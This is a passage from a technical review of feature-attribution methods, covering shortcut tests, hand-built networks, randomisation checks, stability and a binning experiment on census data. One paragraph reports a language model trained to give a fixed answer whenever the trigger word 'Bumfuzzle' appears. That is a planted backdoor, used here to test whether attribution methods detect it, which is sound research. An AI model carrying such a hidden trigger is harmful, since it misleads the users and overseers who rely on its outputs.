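They sampled real texts, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the labels according to the rule. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted single tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that a token on its own appeared in training but did not predict the label.

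Two checks confirmed that the models used the shortcuts. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, models trained on the mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained only on the original data scored 50%, the same as guessing. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average. An explanation of a shortcut text should therefore put the planted tokens at the top. The main measure, precision, is the share of planted tokens among the top one or two, depending on the size of the shortcut. Averaged over the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, the results were:

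| Method | Recurrent network | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Gradient, mean of the entries | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients (IG), zero baseline | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| IG, padding baseline | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| IG, unknown-word or MASK baseline | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The best method for one network could be among the worst for the other. Minor settings mattered just as much. On BERT, scoring tokens by the length of their gradient vectors found almost every planted token, while averaging the entries of the same vectors found fewer than half. MASK was the best IG baseline for BERT, although it had been the worst in Aghababaei and colleagues' removal test on a related model. With MASK, explaining the probability instead of the raw score reduced precision from 0.65 to 0.46.

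A good result on a simple shortcut didn't carry over to harder ones. On the recurrent network, gradient times input found the single-token shortcut every time, but its precision fell to 0.35 on the token-in-context shortcut in long film reviews.

The accuracy checks show that a model uses a two-token shortcut, but not that it relies equally on both tokens. On the recurrent network, the gradient's length had a precision of 0.50 to 0.56 for all the two-token shortcuts, close to what a method would get by always finding only one of the two tokens. The method could be making an error, or the network may respond more strongly to one token. Precision also ignores the signs and sizes of the scores. The planted tokens have no substitutes, since nothing else in the text reliably predicts the label. A method could therefore pass this test and still miss every important word in a review that makes the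 same point twice.

### Models built by hand

Building the model by hand removes the uncertainty about how it works. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small neural networks directly, so that each network shows one type of behaviour. They used mean squared error to compare attributions with scores derived from each network's design.

One type of network has conflicting features, where a categorical feature cancels the effect of a continuous one. The researchers give the example of a normal temperature, which usually suggests a lower risk of death but means less if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. Another type has interacting features, where a category changes the weight of a continuous feature, as when salary affects a credit score differently for older and younger clients. The errors were:

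| Method | Conflicting, built by hand | Conflicting, trained | Interacting, built by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.000 |
| IG | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 |
| LIME, ordinary regression | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 |
| LIME, lasso regression | 0.092 | 0.113 | 0.090 |

Shapley sampling, which averages each feature's effect over random orderings, did best on the conflicting features built by hand. Gradient methods gave both features in a conflict a score of zero because the cancellation made the network's internal slopes zero. They did better on trained networks, perhaps because training spreads the conflict over many neurons. But the trained networks only approximated the intended function, so their correct scores are less certain.

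Knowing the model exactly doesn't settle which scores are right. Suppose a model outputs 3 if feature x is present and feature c is absent, and 0 otherwise, and that the input contains both features. For conflicts like this, Lee and colleagues define the right scores by removing c first and then x. Removing c raises the output from 0 to 3, so c gets −3, and removing x lowers it back to 0, so x gets +3. In the opposite order, neither removal changes the output, so both features get zero, as they do with the gradient methods. Shapley values average the two orders and give c −1.5 and x +1.5, so even an exact Shapley calculation would be counted as wrong under Lee and colleagues' definition.

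For interacting features, the researchers reversed the order and removed the continuous feature first. With this definition, the gradient methods made no errors, but Shapley sampling did. Which method performed better therefore depended partly on the order of removal.

The gap between KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling has a different cause, since both estimate the same values. With 20 features, KernelSHAP's poor results are more likely to come from sampling too few coalitions than from its linear surrogate. Lee and colleagues attribute them to the surrogate, but its regression gives exact Shapley values when it includes every coalition.

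A test with a known answer is more convincing when every reasonable definition of importance agrees on that answer. In one test, a network had features that added the same amount to every class's raw score. These features could not affect the predicted probabilities, so any sensible method should give them a score of zero. DeepLIFT's error was 62.9 with the default settings of Captum, a widely used attribution library, but 0 when the researchers followed the original DeepLIFT paper's recommendations, which showed that the fault was in the software.

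Lee and colleagues also trained a language model with one billion parameters to answer with one fixed token whenever a prompt contained the trigger word "Bumfuzzle". They measured the trigger's score as a share of all positive scores. In the version with the strongest training, this share averaged 1.00 for removing one token at a time, a method that suits a trigger that works alone. It averaged 0.67 for Shapley sampling, 0.37 for LIME, 0.14 for KernelSHAP and 0.04 for IG. With gentler training, no method averaged more than 0.08.

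### Randomised weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) used a test that doesn't require knowing the correct explanation. It replaced a trained image network's weights with random ones and recomputed the saliency maps. Some methods' maps changed very little. A map that stays the same when the learned weights are replaced can't be evidence of what the network learned.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence, since a method that generated random scores from the network's weights would also pass. Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that uninformative maps can do well on such tests. They also found that if researchers randomise only the later layers, strong signals from the earlier layers can still affect the output, so we should expect the maps to stay partly the same. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argued that some of the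 original failures may be due to the chosen image tasks rather than the methods.

One-hot columns create a similar problem. In Patel's census table, 102 of the 106 model inputs are one-hot columns, and only eight equal 1 for any one person. Gradient times input gives the other 94 a score of zero whatever the weights are, so a trained network and a random one would usually have nonzero scores in the same 12 columns. The maps would look similar because of the encoding, even if the sizes and signs of the scores changed. Comparing only those 12 columns avoids this problem.

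*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns randomisation into a statistical test. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish. The analyst first chooses a statistic that measures how well an explanation fits, such as the correlation between the scores and the actual effects of changing each input. The analyst then computes it for the trained network and for B randomised networks with the same architecture:

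p = (1 + number of randomised networks that fit at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The method doesn't require retraining the network.

The paper's experiments test probes instead of feature attributions. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's internal values. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer of BERT, but their accuracy at every layer was statistically indistinguishable from that of probes on 100 randomised networks. Comparing probes only with random guessing can therefore be misleading, because random layers still pass on much of the information in the words. The same problem could arise with an attribution method that highlights distinctive words in any network.

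A low p-value means that an explanation fits the trained network better than similar explanations fit random ones. It doesn't rule out other explanations that fit equally well. In the paper's example, a network has two internal copies of its input and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. Explanations that mention only the first copy, only the second or both all reproduce the output. Researchers can tell them apart only by setting the copies independently, and until they do, the paper recommends reporting all three.

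### Repeating the explanation

An explanation that changes when nothing important has changed is hard to rely on. The simplest check is to rerun the software on the same model and input. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* reports that SHAP scores can differ substantially between such runs. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) compared the stability of several methods on tabular data. SHAP was generally more stable than LIME, which was more stable than a method that produced random explanations.

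A stricter check is to retrain the model. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* fine-tuned one pretrained speech model nine times with different random seeds. The models identified speakers, speakers' gender or the intent of a spoken command with at least 99% accuracy. For each recording, the paper measured how much the highest-scoring 20% of the input overlapped between each pair of models. With random scores, the overlap would be about 20%.

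IG was generally the most consistent method on fine-grained input, but its overlap stayed below 50% for most tasks. The best result was a median of about 70% for gender, with a wide spread between pairs of models. LIME was often barely above chance when it altered segments of a hundredth of a second. Removing whole words gave consistent results only for spoken commands, where a few words determine the answer.

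The researchers assumed that such similar models rely on similar parts of a recording. But a voice contains many clues to a speaker's identity, and two models could reach the same answer using different clues. Low overlap may then reflect a real difference between the models rather than an unreliable method. High overlap doesn't prove faithfulness either, since a method that always highlighted the first second of a recording would produce perfect overlap. The zeros in one-hot columns also raise agreement between retrained models, and this can count against a method in a randomisation test but in its favour here.

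Other tests keep the model and change the input slightly. Pereira and colleagues made 20 slightly altered copies of each row and measured how much the explanation changed. Small numerical changes like these produce fractional categories in one-hot columns. Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026), in *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, used plausible rows instead. They searched for counterfactuals, which are altered rows that receive a different prediction. They pooled the results from several random seeds, removed duplicates, kept the rows closest to the original and measured how much each feature's SHAP score changed. They tested logistic regression, neural networks and decision trees on four tables common in fairness research, and report that small, realistic changes can shift the scores considerably.

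Some of that shift is unavoidable. If a counterfactual raises the model's raw score from −0.2 to +0.2, completeness requires the sum of the SHAP scores to rise by 0.4. In a linear model, the whole increase correctly goes to the features that changed. A large shift is therefore worrying only if it is much larger than the change in the output, or if it affects features that neither changed nor interact with those that did. The researchers used marginal replacement, so the calculation still relies on unsupported rows.

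### When the tests disagree

Different tests can give different results for the same explanation. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) compared faithfulness metrics on tabular classification problems and found that they disagreed, which leaves users unsure which explanation to trust.

Infidelity shows how this happens. It changes the input by a random amount I and compares the change that the scores φ predict with the change in the model's output:

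infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Lower infidelity is better. For the earlier risk model a²b³ at (1, 1), the gradient is (2, 3), and the Shapley values from the baseline (0, 0) are (0.5, 0.5). If I is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, infidelity is about 0.01 for the gradient and 0.10 for the Shapley values. If the test instead sets a, b or both to 0, each with equal probability, infidelity is 7 for the gradient and 0.17 for the Shapley values. The noise test favours the gradient by using values that no applicant can have.

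Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe this as a general problem with tests that alter inputs in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*. Once a tester chooses how to alter the inputs and measure the error, the best explanation is by definition the one with the least error. Han and colleagues had already described attribution methods as minimising such errors too, so a test can favour a method simply because both alter inputs the same way.

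Rawal and colleagues also object to comparing explanations with fixed "true" scores. For linear models, benchmarks often use the model's coefficients as the correct explanation of every prediction, although predictions for people with different incomes may need different explanations. The benchmarks also use measures such as feature agreement and rank agreement, which depend only on the order and sign of the scores. An explanation therefore gets the same result whether the coefficients are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98.

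### Testing with real rows only

Rawal and colleagues propose a test called AXE (Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation) that needs neither altered inputs nor true scores:

1. Take the n features that the explanation ranks highest for one person.
2. Find the k people in the data who are most similar to that person on those features, ignoring all others.
3. Use the model's predictions for these neighbours to predict its output for the person.
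4. Repeat this for everyone, and report how often the result matches the model's actual prediction.

Suppose a model uses only the first of two features, approving people when it is positive and rejecting them otherwise. If an explanation ranks the first feature highest, the neighbours nearly always have the same prediction as the person, and AXE is close to 1. If it ranks the second feature highest, the neighbours are a mixture of approved and rejected people, and AXE is about 0.5 when both groups are equally common.

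The researchers tested AXE on ten models designed to deceive LIME or SHAP. Each model discriminated by race or sex on real rows but behaved differently on the unsupported rows that these methods create, so that an irrelevant feature appeared important. A good test should score explanations that rank the protected feature first above those that rank an irrelevant one first. AXE did so for all ten models. A common test that adds noise to the top features failed for three models, and a version that adds it to the least important ones failed for seven. For one credit model, AXE gave the correct explanations 1.00 and the misleading ones 0.68, while the test with noise on the top features gave them 0.03 and 0.15 respectively.

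This is strong evidence that AXE can detect this kind of deception, but the test measures how well features predict the model's output, not whether the model uses them. An exact copy of the protected column would score as highly as the original. Conditional replacement has a similar limitation.

Discrete columns can also make the choice of neighbours arbitrary. If the top feature is home ownership, thousands of people may match the applicant exactly, and AXE uses only k of them. If the model approves 90% of applicants, even a useless feature can score about 0.9, because most neighbours of any applicant were approved. AXE uses the sizes of the scores only to select the top features and ignores their signs, so it could confirm that age belongs in Ann's explanation, but not whether her age counted for or against her.

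## A controlled case: one income model explained many times

An explanation may change because of the input, the model or the random sampling inside the explanation software. Patel designed an experiment to tell some of these causes apart. It took 62 minutes on 12 processor cores, so readers could apply the same design to their own models.

The experiment measures how much a person's score for age changes when ages are binned, and whether the change differs between KernelSHAP and LIME. The model is a random forest of 200 decision trees, trained on 32,561 people in the UCI Adult census table. Patel trained it once on exact ages, then added a step before the model that replaced each age with the midpoint of its bin. The six binnings used three, five or ten bins, with either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people. Patel explained the model's predictions for the same 120 people with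 exact ages and with each binning, three times with KernelSHAP and five times with LIME.

Three bins represent age crudely. With bins of equal width, everyone under about 41 is treated as 29.2 years old. With bins holding equal numbers of people, the top bin covers ages 44 to 90, and everyone in it is treated as 67. Both methods change ages by 6.4 years on average.

### Decisions before the first run

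Patel dropped two columns, one that duplicated education and one that held a census weight, which records how many people a row represents and doesn't describe the person. Patel treated missing values as their own category, so every person stayed in the table. The function that calls the model did the one-hot encoding internally, so both methods explained 12 columns instead of 106.

Patel used 40 real rows as background data. SHAP's documentation suggests summarising larger datasets with k-means, which averages groups of similar rows, but averaged category codes can be meaningless. The k-means version in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* rounds each average to a value that occurs in the column, but this doesn't solve the problem for categories, because the average of occupation codes 2 and 6 is 4, which may be an unrelated occupation. On a credit dataset, k-means made scores more repeatable,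 but they were roughly three to eight times as far from the full-background scores as scores from randomly drawn rows were.

Patel also switched off feature selection. Since version 0.47.0, KernelSHAP has kept only ten features by default, and LIME also returns ten, so two of the 12 columns would otherwise have had no score. Patel used SHAP 0.54.1 but describes an older default, which chose the number of features by a statistical criterion and applied only when the software sampled less than 20% of the possible coalitions. Patel sampled 37%, so the older default would not have removed any features.

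Patel also had to turn off LIME's own binning, which would have grouped the "exact" ages into quartiles. Without binning, LIME's age score is a slope per standard deviation of age, while KernelSHAP's is a difference in probability. To compare the two methods, Patel divided each score by the sum of the absolute scores. When comparing a method with itself, Patel kept the original units.

The random seed depended on the person and the run, but not on the binning. For example, Ann's second KernelSHAP run would use the same coalitions with and without bins, so only the binning would differ.

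### What binning means for KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP builds each altered row from person x's values for the columns in a coalition S and background row b's values for the other columns. We write this row as splice(x, b, S), and we write q for the binning step, which changes only age.

Binning can come after splicing, as in Patel's set-up, or before it. If S includes age, both orders give the row x's binned age. If it doesn't, both give the row b's binned age. The other columns are the same either way, so

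q(splice(x, b, S)) = splice(q(x), q(b), S)

The model f therefore receives the same rows in both cases and returns the same outputs. Every coalition has the same value, and the regression produces the same scores. For a set B of background rows and the same sampled coalitions,

KernelSHAP(f after q, x, B) = KernelSHAP(f, q(x), q(B))

Explaining a model that receives binned ages through a binning step therefore gives the same result as binning the ages of the person and the comparison group first, then explaining the unchanged model. Patel checked this on 12 people with two ways of binning and found a difference of exactly zero.

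The derivation works for any step that changes each column separately, such as taking the logarithm of income. It doesn't work for a step that combines columns, such as computing a debt-to-income ratio, because a spliced row can pair one person's debt with another's income.

The identity also explains how age's score can change when the prediction doesn't. Suppose a linear model adds 0.01 per year of age, the person is 67, and the background consists of two people aged 45 and 55. With exact ages, age scores 0.01 · (67 − 50) = 0.17. If ages are instead grouped into three equal-frequency bins, all three people's ages become 67. The person's input and prediction are unchanged, but age now scores zero because the background ages are also 67. Each score is correct for the background it uses.

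### Why LIME has no such identity

LIME builds its rows by sampling values rather than by splicing. According to its documentation, when LIME's own binning is off, it draws these values from a normal distribution centred by default on the training average instead of the person's value. It then fits its regression to the exact sampled ages, although the model's outputs depend on the binned ages.

With three equal-width bins, the model gives the same output for two otherwise identical artificial people aged 20 and 40, but the regression treats them as 20 years apart. Giving LIME binned training data instead would change the average and spread of the ages it draws. Patel ran both versions on the same people, and the coefficients differed by up to 0.016.

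### The seed-noise floor

Patel compared runs that used exact ages but different seeds to measure how much random sampling alone changes the scores. The age score typically changed by 0.00036 for KernelSHAP and 0.00226 for LIME. These values are the seed-noise floors, and a binning counts as having an effect beyond noise only if it typically changes the score by more than the method's floor.

| Binning | KernelSHAP change | Relative to floor | LIME change | Relative to floor |
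|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 equal widths | 0.0215 | 59.4 | 0.0073 | 3.23 |
| 5 equal widths | 0.0033 | 9.1 | 0.0013 | 0.59 |
| 10 equal widths | 0.0012 | 3.4 | 0.0001 | 0.06 |
| 3 equal numbers | 0.0062 | 17.0 | 0.0026 | 1.15 |
| 5 equal numbers | 0.0036 | 9.9 | 0.0022 | 0.99 |
| 10 equal numbers | 0.0009 | 2.4 | 0.0002 | 0.10 |

KernelSHAP exceeded its floor for all six binnings, while LIME did so for only two, both with three bins. Without the floor, an analyst might have reported six effects for LIME. When Patel converted the scores to shares, only one LIME result exceeded the floor.

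Binning can affect the score even when the ratio is below 1. The runs with and without bins share their random draws, so much of the noise cancels out, while the floor compares runs with different draws. LIME's ratio of 0.06 means that rerunning LIME would typically change the age score far more than using ten equal-width bins would.

The floor also depends on the number of samples. KernelSHAP used 1,500 of the 4,096 possible coalitions. With all of them, repeated runs would have agreed exactly, and any change would have exceeded the floor. Each KernelSHAP explanation also used 60,000 model outputs, 12 times LIME's 5,000. With 60,000 samples, LIME's floor should fall to about 0.0007, and its changes would probably exceed the floor for four binnings instead of two. The difference between six binnings for KernelSHAP and two for LIME is therefore partly due to the unequal number of model outputs.

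KernelSHAP's noise floor may also be too low, because Patel reports varying the seeds but not the 40 background rows. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* redrew 100 background rows five times while keeping each model fixed. For a neural network trained on a table of 45,000 borrowers, the top feature differed between runs in 42.9% of pairwise comparisons. The software had enough samples to cover every coalition, so the background rows probably caused the differences. On a much smaller German credit table, the usual top feature stayed first in about 96–97% of runs. Redrawing the rows in Patel's experiment would show whether the small effects of ten bins still exceed the noise.

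Measured as shares, KernelSHAP's changes were 3 to 14 times as large as LIME's. Patel gives three possible reasons. Completeness forces KernelSHAP to divide any change in output among the features, while LIME's intercept can absorb it. LIME's straight line may also average out the steps between bins. Finally, noise may hide a larger LIME effect, but this seems less likely because noise tends to increase absolute differences, and the shared draws remove much of it. Patel suggests narrowing LIME's kernel until its neighbourhood is smaller than a bin, which should reveal a larger effect if averaging is the cause.

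### Did the predictions change?

A score may change simply because the model's prediction changed, so Patel also recorded each prediction with and without bins. A flip is a change in the predicted class. A score change counts as large if it exceeds the 95th percentile of KernelSHAP's seed noise.

| Binning | People whose prediction flipped | Large KernelSHAP change without a flip |
|---|---|---|
| 3 equal widths | 5.8% | 94% |
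| 5 equal widths | 1.7% | 73% |
| 10 equal widths | 0.8% | 52% |
| 3 equal numbers | 1.7% | 90% |
| 5 equal numbers | 3.3% | 85% |
| 10 equal numbers | 0.8% | 45% |

Binning changed the prediction for between one and seven of the 120 people. The area under the ROC curve on the full test set fell from 0.9138 to 0.9097 at worst. Binning also changed many explanations, but an analyst who checked only accuracy would conclude that it was harmless.

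However, "large" here means larger than the noise, which was tiny. With ten equal-count bins, 45% of people had a large change without a flip, but the median change was only 0.09 percentage points. With three equal-width bins, the median change was about two percentage points, which could matter to someone comparing the sizes of two scores.

Counting flips also misses changes in probability that don't cross the threshold. The median change in probability was at most 0.0052, and people with larger changes tended to have larger changes in their KernelSHAP age score (rank correlation 0.42 to 0.76, depending on the binning). Part of the effect on the explanations therefore reflects real changes in the model's output.

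The methods' own checks didn't reveal the effect. KernelSHAP's scores added up correctly for every binning, as its regression requires. LIME's surrogate had a median R² of 0.543 to 0.545 across the binnings, so it typically explained about 54% of the variation in the model's output near a person.

### Stable rankings and large rank drops

Patel reports that binning barely changed the feature rankings. For every binning, the median rank correlation with the original ranking was at least 0.979, and the median overlap with the original top three features was 100%. Hwang and colleagues, by contrast, found that age fell from first to fifth place for one person when they put ages into 12 bins and kept the model fixed.

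These results are compatible, because a rank correlation over 12 features changes little when only one feature moves. The correlation is 0.979 if age drops two places and the two features below it each move up one, and still 0.93 if age drops from first to fifth. In Patel's experiment, three equal-width bins changed age's rank for 80% of people under KernelSHAP and 62% under LIME.

A median overlap of 100% means only that at least half of the people kept the same top three features, so it doesn't support Patel's statement that the top of the ranking never moves. Hwang and colleagues' example is one person for whom age originally ranked first, so it doesn't show how common such drops in rank are.

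The set-ups also differed. Hwang and colleagues ranked one-hot columns separately and found their largest shifts in retrained models. Patel also trained a second forest on binned ages and explained its predictions for 60 people. With that forest, KernelSHAP's typical change in age's share was about twice as large as with the fixed forest and five bins. An auditor concerned about age discrimination would learn more from the number of people for whom age enters or leaves the top three than from a median correlation.

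### How far the results apply

Patel studied one feature, one dataset and one type of model, so the ratios to the floor may be quite different elsewhere. Even within this study, the results depend on which value represents each bin. With five equal-width bins, using the median age in each bin instead of the midpoint raised KernelSHAP's change in share from 0.0092 to 0.0122 and lowered LIME's from 0.0026 to 0.0005.

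Both methods also used unsupported rows, such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate. The experiment measured how much the explanations changed but didn't test whether any was faithful to the model.

### What to record

Sarpong and Commey's checklist covers most of the settings that another analyst would need to reproduce and interpret an explanation. They offer it as a proposal, not an agreed standard. Applied to this experiment, it looks like this:

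| Item | What to report | Patel's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model and output | Random forest; probability of earning over $50,000 |
| 2 | Features, grouping and display | 12 readable columns; original scores and shares |
| 3 | Baseline or background data | 40 training rows for KernelSHAP; training statistics for LIME |
| 4 | Replacement of absent features | Marginal replacement for KernelSHAP; separate draws for each column in LIME |
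| 5 | Path or sampling design | Randomly sampled coalitions for KernelSHAP; randomly drawn artificial rows for LIME |
| 6 | Properties the scores satisfy | Completeness for KernelSHAP, but not for LIME |
| 7 | Samples, seeds and uncertainty | 1,500 coalitions and three runs; 5,000 artificial rows and five runs; both noise floors |
| 8 | Sanity checks | No test with a randomised model reported |
| 9 | Faithfulness and stability | Stability across seeds and binnings; no test of faithfulness |
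| 10 | Known weaknesses | Altered rows may combine values that no person has |

For handcrafted features, the second item should also include the bin edges, the value that represents each bin and any merged categories. An analyst should say whether the model was trained on the binned values or received them only when the software computed the explanation.

The third and seventh items need care when the background is a sample. Sarpong and Commey use TreeSHAP with 1,000 reference rows in their own credit-risk example but do not report the sampling error. The calculation is exact for those rows, but a different 1,000 would give somewhat different scores. A report should state how the analyst chose the rows and how much the scores changed with a new sample.

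Recording the library version and the actual value of each setting is safer than writing "default settings", because defaults can change and sources can disagree about them. SHAP's default for feature selection changed in version 0.47.0. LIME's documentation gives the default kernel width as 0.75√d for d columns, which is 2.6 for 12 columns, while the formula that Garreau and von Luxburg analysed gives 3.0.

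## What may be concluded from a score

Readers usually conclude from a score that a feature didn't matter, that increasing it would raise the output, that its column can be dropped, or that the feature matters outside the model. Each of these conclusions can be false even when the software has computed the scores exactly. Each can also be checked more directly, which often takes little compute for discrete inputs.

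### When the score is zero

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials. Its researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain rules had no effect on the hazard ratio, the trial's measure of patient survival. A model with two yes/no features shows why this doesn't follow:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
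|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 |

Suppose all four inputs are equally common and we explain the output for (1, 1). The average output is 1.5 with neither feature present, 1 with only feature 1, 0.5 with only feature 2, and 1 with both. Adding feature 1 first lowers the average by 0.5 and adding it second raises it by 0.5, so it scores 0. Adding feature 2 first lowers the average by 1 and adding it second changes nothing, so it scores −0.5.

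When feature 1 is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of feature 2. Changing feature 1 alone lowers the output to 0. Feature 1 is therefore the only feature that can change this output by itself, but its score is zero.

### Relevant and irrelevant features

Marques-Silva and Huang (2024), in *Explainability is Not a Game*, use such cases to argue that Shapley scores can mislead people about which features matter. They compare the scores with a logic-based definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the applicant's values guarantees the same prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

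In the two-feature model, feature 1 forms the only minimal sufficient set, so it is relevant and feature 2 is irrelevant. The definition also counts two features as relevant when each is sufficient without the other. For example, the earlier model flags anyone who rents or has missed a payment, so both features are relevant for an applicant to whom both apply.

Marques-Silva and Huang describe a college that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. Its decision tree predicts one activity for every honours student. For other students, the prediction depends on their field of study and on whether they come from an urban household. For an honours student from an urban household who studies science, only honours status is relevant to the prediction.

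Suppose that, among students without honours, the tree predicts seven activities for urban arts students, four for non-urban arts students and none for the rest. The Shapley scores are then 0 for honours status, 0.083 for the urban household and −0.5 for science. If the predictions of seven and four change to three and two, honours status scores 0.278 and ranks first. The predictions for honours students don't change, so the new ranking comes entirely from the predictions for students without honours.

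### Averages and class labels

One reply is that a Shapley score measures how much a feature's value shifts the average output. In the two-feature model, the shifts of −0.5 and +0.5 cancel, so zero is the correct average. Feature 2's nonzero score doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because feature 2 affects the output when feature 1 is unknown.

This reply justifies the calculation but not the usual interpretation of it. In a preliminary version of the article, *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), Marques-Silva and Huang quote a 2010 paper that says any feature with no influence "on the prediction" will be assigned a contribution of zero. A reader would naturally take that to mean the prediction being explained.

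Another reply applies when the outputs are class labels. If 0, 1 and 4 stand for "refuse", "approve" and "refer to a manager", their average means nothing. Relabelling class 4 as class 2 would change the scores of features 1 and 2 from 0 and −0.5 to 0.25 and −0.25, although the model's decisions would stay the same. The analyst should explain an indicator that equals 1 for class 1 and 0 for every other class. Feature 1 then scores 0.5 and feature 2 scores 0, which agrees with their relevance.

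The indicator doesn't help, though, if the model's output is already 0 or 1. Suppose a lender's model sends an application to manual review when the applicant is a new customer and exactly one of three documents is missing. A new customer has supplied all three, so the model doesn't request a review. The three documents together guarantee this result whether or not the customer is new. But if all 16 inputs are equally common, being a new customer scores 0.172 and each document scores −0.120. Explaining the opposite class only reverses the signs.

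This model has the same structure as one in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*. Another of the paper's models shows the opposite error. Suppose a lender approves new customers if bureau B reports a good record and existing customers if bureau A does. For a new customer with good records at both, bureau A scores 0.125, bureau B scores 0.375 and customer type scores 0. Customer type is still relevant, because being new and having a good record at bureau B are together sufficient for approval. The paper proves that there are models with arbitrarily many features that have such errors.

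Marques-Silva and Huang also counted how often these errors occur among all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for at least one of the 16 possible inputs, and in 1.9%, an irrelevant feature had the highest score for at least one input. An irrelevant feature had the highest score in only 1,664 of the roughly one million combinations of function and input, or about 0.16%. The count covers every such function rather than a sample of trained models, so these figures don't show how often the errors affect real explanations.

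Relevance doesn't measure how much a feature matters. It also depends on sufficiency, which has to hold for every possible input, including inputs that describe people who can't exist. If a model uses housing status only for 20-year-olds with 30 years of work experience, housing could be relevant to someone's prediction even though it never affects a real applicant.

### Scores based on sufficient sets

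Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, blame the value function for these errors and keep Shapley's formula. Their replacement sets v(S) to 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the prediction and to 0 otherwise. They prove that a feature's score is then zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. Applying this rule to the examples above gives:

| Model | Feature | Ordinary score | Revised score |
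|---|---|---|---|
| Two features | feature 1 | 0 | 1 |
| | feature 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Manual review | new customer | 0.172 | 0 |
| | each document | −0.120 | 1/3 |
| Two bureaus | bureau A | 0.125 | 1/6 |
| | bureau B | 0.375 | 2/3 |
| | customer type | 0 | 1/6 |

The revised scores are never negative and always add up to 1, so they can't show whether a feature raised the output or by how much. For numerical predictions, the analyst must also decide how large a change counts as a different output, and this choice can determine which features are relevant. In the paper's example, the prediction is 1, and changing feature 1 raises it to 1.5. The paper treats this as a different output, although the two outputs count as the same under its stated tolerance of 0.5. With that tolerance, both features would be relevant instead of only one.

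The revised scores are also hard to compute. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing them is NP-hard even for a class of logical circuits whose ordinary Shapley values take polynomial time. They therefore also propose a faster method, which runs ordinary SHAP on an indicator of whether the prediction stays the same instead of on the model. In a test on six small trees known to cause problems, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs, while the modified version never did. But the modified version is not guaranteed to work, since it does not solve the manual-review example.

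To find out whether one feature could have changed a prediction, an analyst can rerun the model with each of the feature's other valid values. For customer type, this takes one extra run. If the prediction stays the same, another feature may be enough to keep it there, so the analyst should also try changing the feature and its likely substitutes together. The cancer researchers could likewise have removed a rule and recalculated the hazard ratio.

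### When the score is positive

A feature can have a positive score even when increasing it would lower the output. Suppose a linear model lowers the probability of approval by 0.05 for each missed payment, and the average applicant has missed two. Someone with no missed payments gets a score of −0.05 · (0 − 2) = +0.10. The score is positive because this person has missed fewer payments than average, but missing one would still lower the probability.

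For a linear model, dividing the score by the distance from the average recovers the coefficient, here 0.10 / (−2) = −0.05. This doesn't work for more flexible models. Suppose two models use only income, and both give a 0.55 probability of approval at $60,000 and 0.30 at the baseline of $40,000. Completeness requires an income score of +0.25 under both models for an applicant who earns $60,000. At $65,000, one model might give 0.60 and the other 0.50, so a raise to $65,000 would help the applicant under the first model and hurt under the second.

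Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They consider a user who wants to know what happens when one feature moves by up to δ from its current value. The user has two possible answers in mind, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls", and chooses between them by applying some rule to the scores. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The scores are complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Shapley values and integrated gradients (IG) both qualify.
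- The feature can take every value in an interval somewhat wider than the range of interest, and the background data sometimes fall in the part of that interval outside the range.
- The possible models include ones that combine either behaviour inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Moderately large neural networks meet this condition.

Specificity is the probability that the rule correctly recognises the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the same for the second, both taken for the worst case among the possible models. Under these assumptions, every rule satisfies

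specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip already achieves a sum of 1, so no rule based on the scores can guarantee anything better.

The proof generalises the income example. The researchers choose a behaviour near the applicant and any target score, then adjust the model outside the range until the average output over the background data produces that score. They do this for one model whose output rises near the applicant and for another whose output falls. Both models have the same scores, so any rule based on the scores must give the same answer for both.

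The theorem shows that misleading models exist, but not that training tends to produce them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study the average case for one-feature models of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. For the input and background data they consider, the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.
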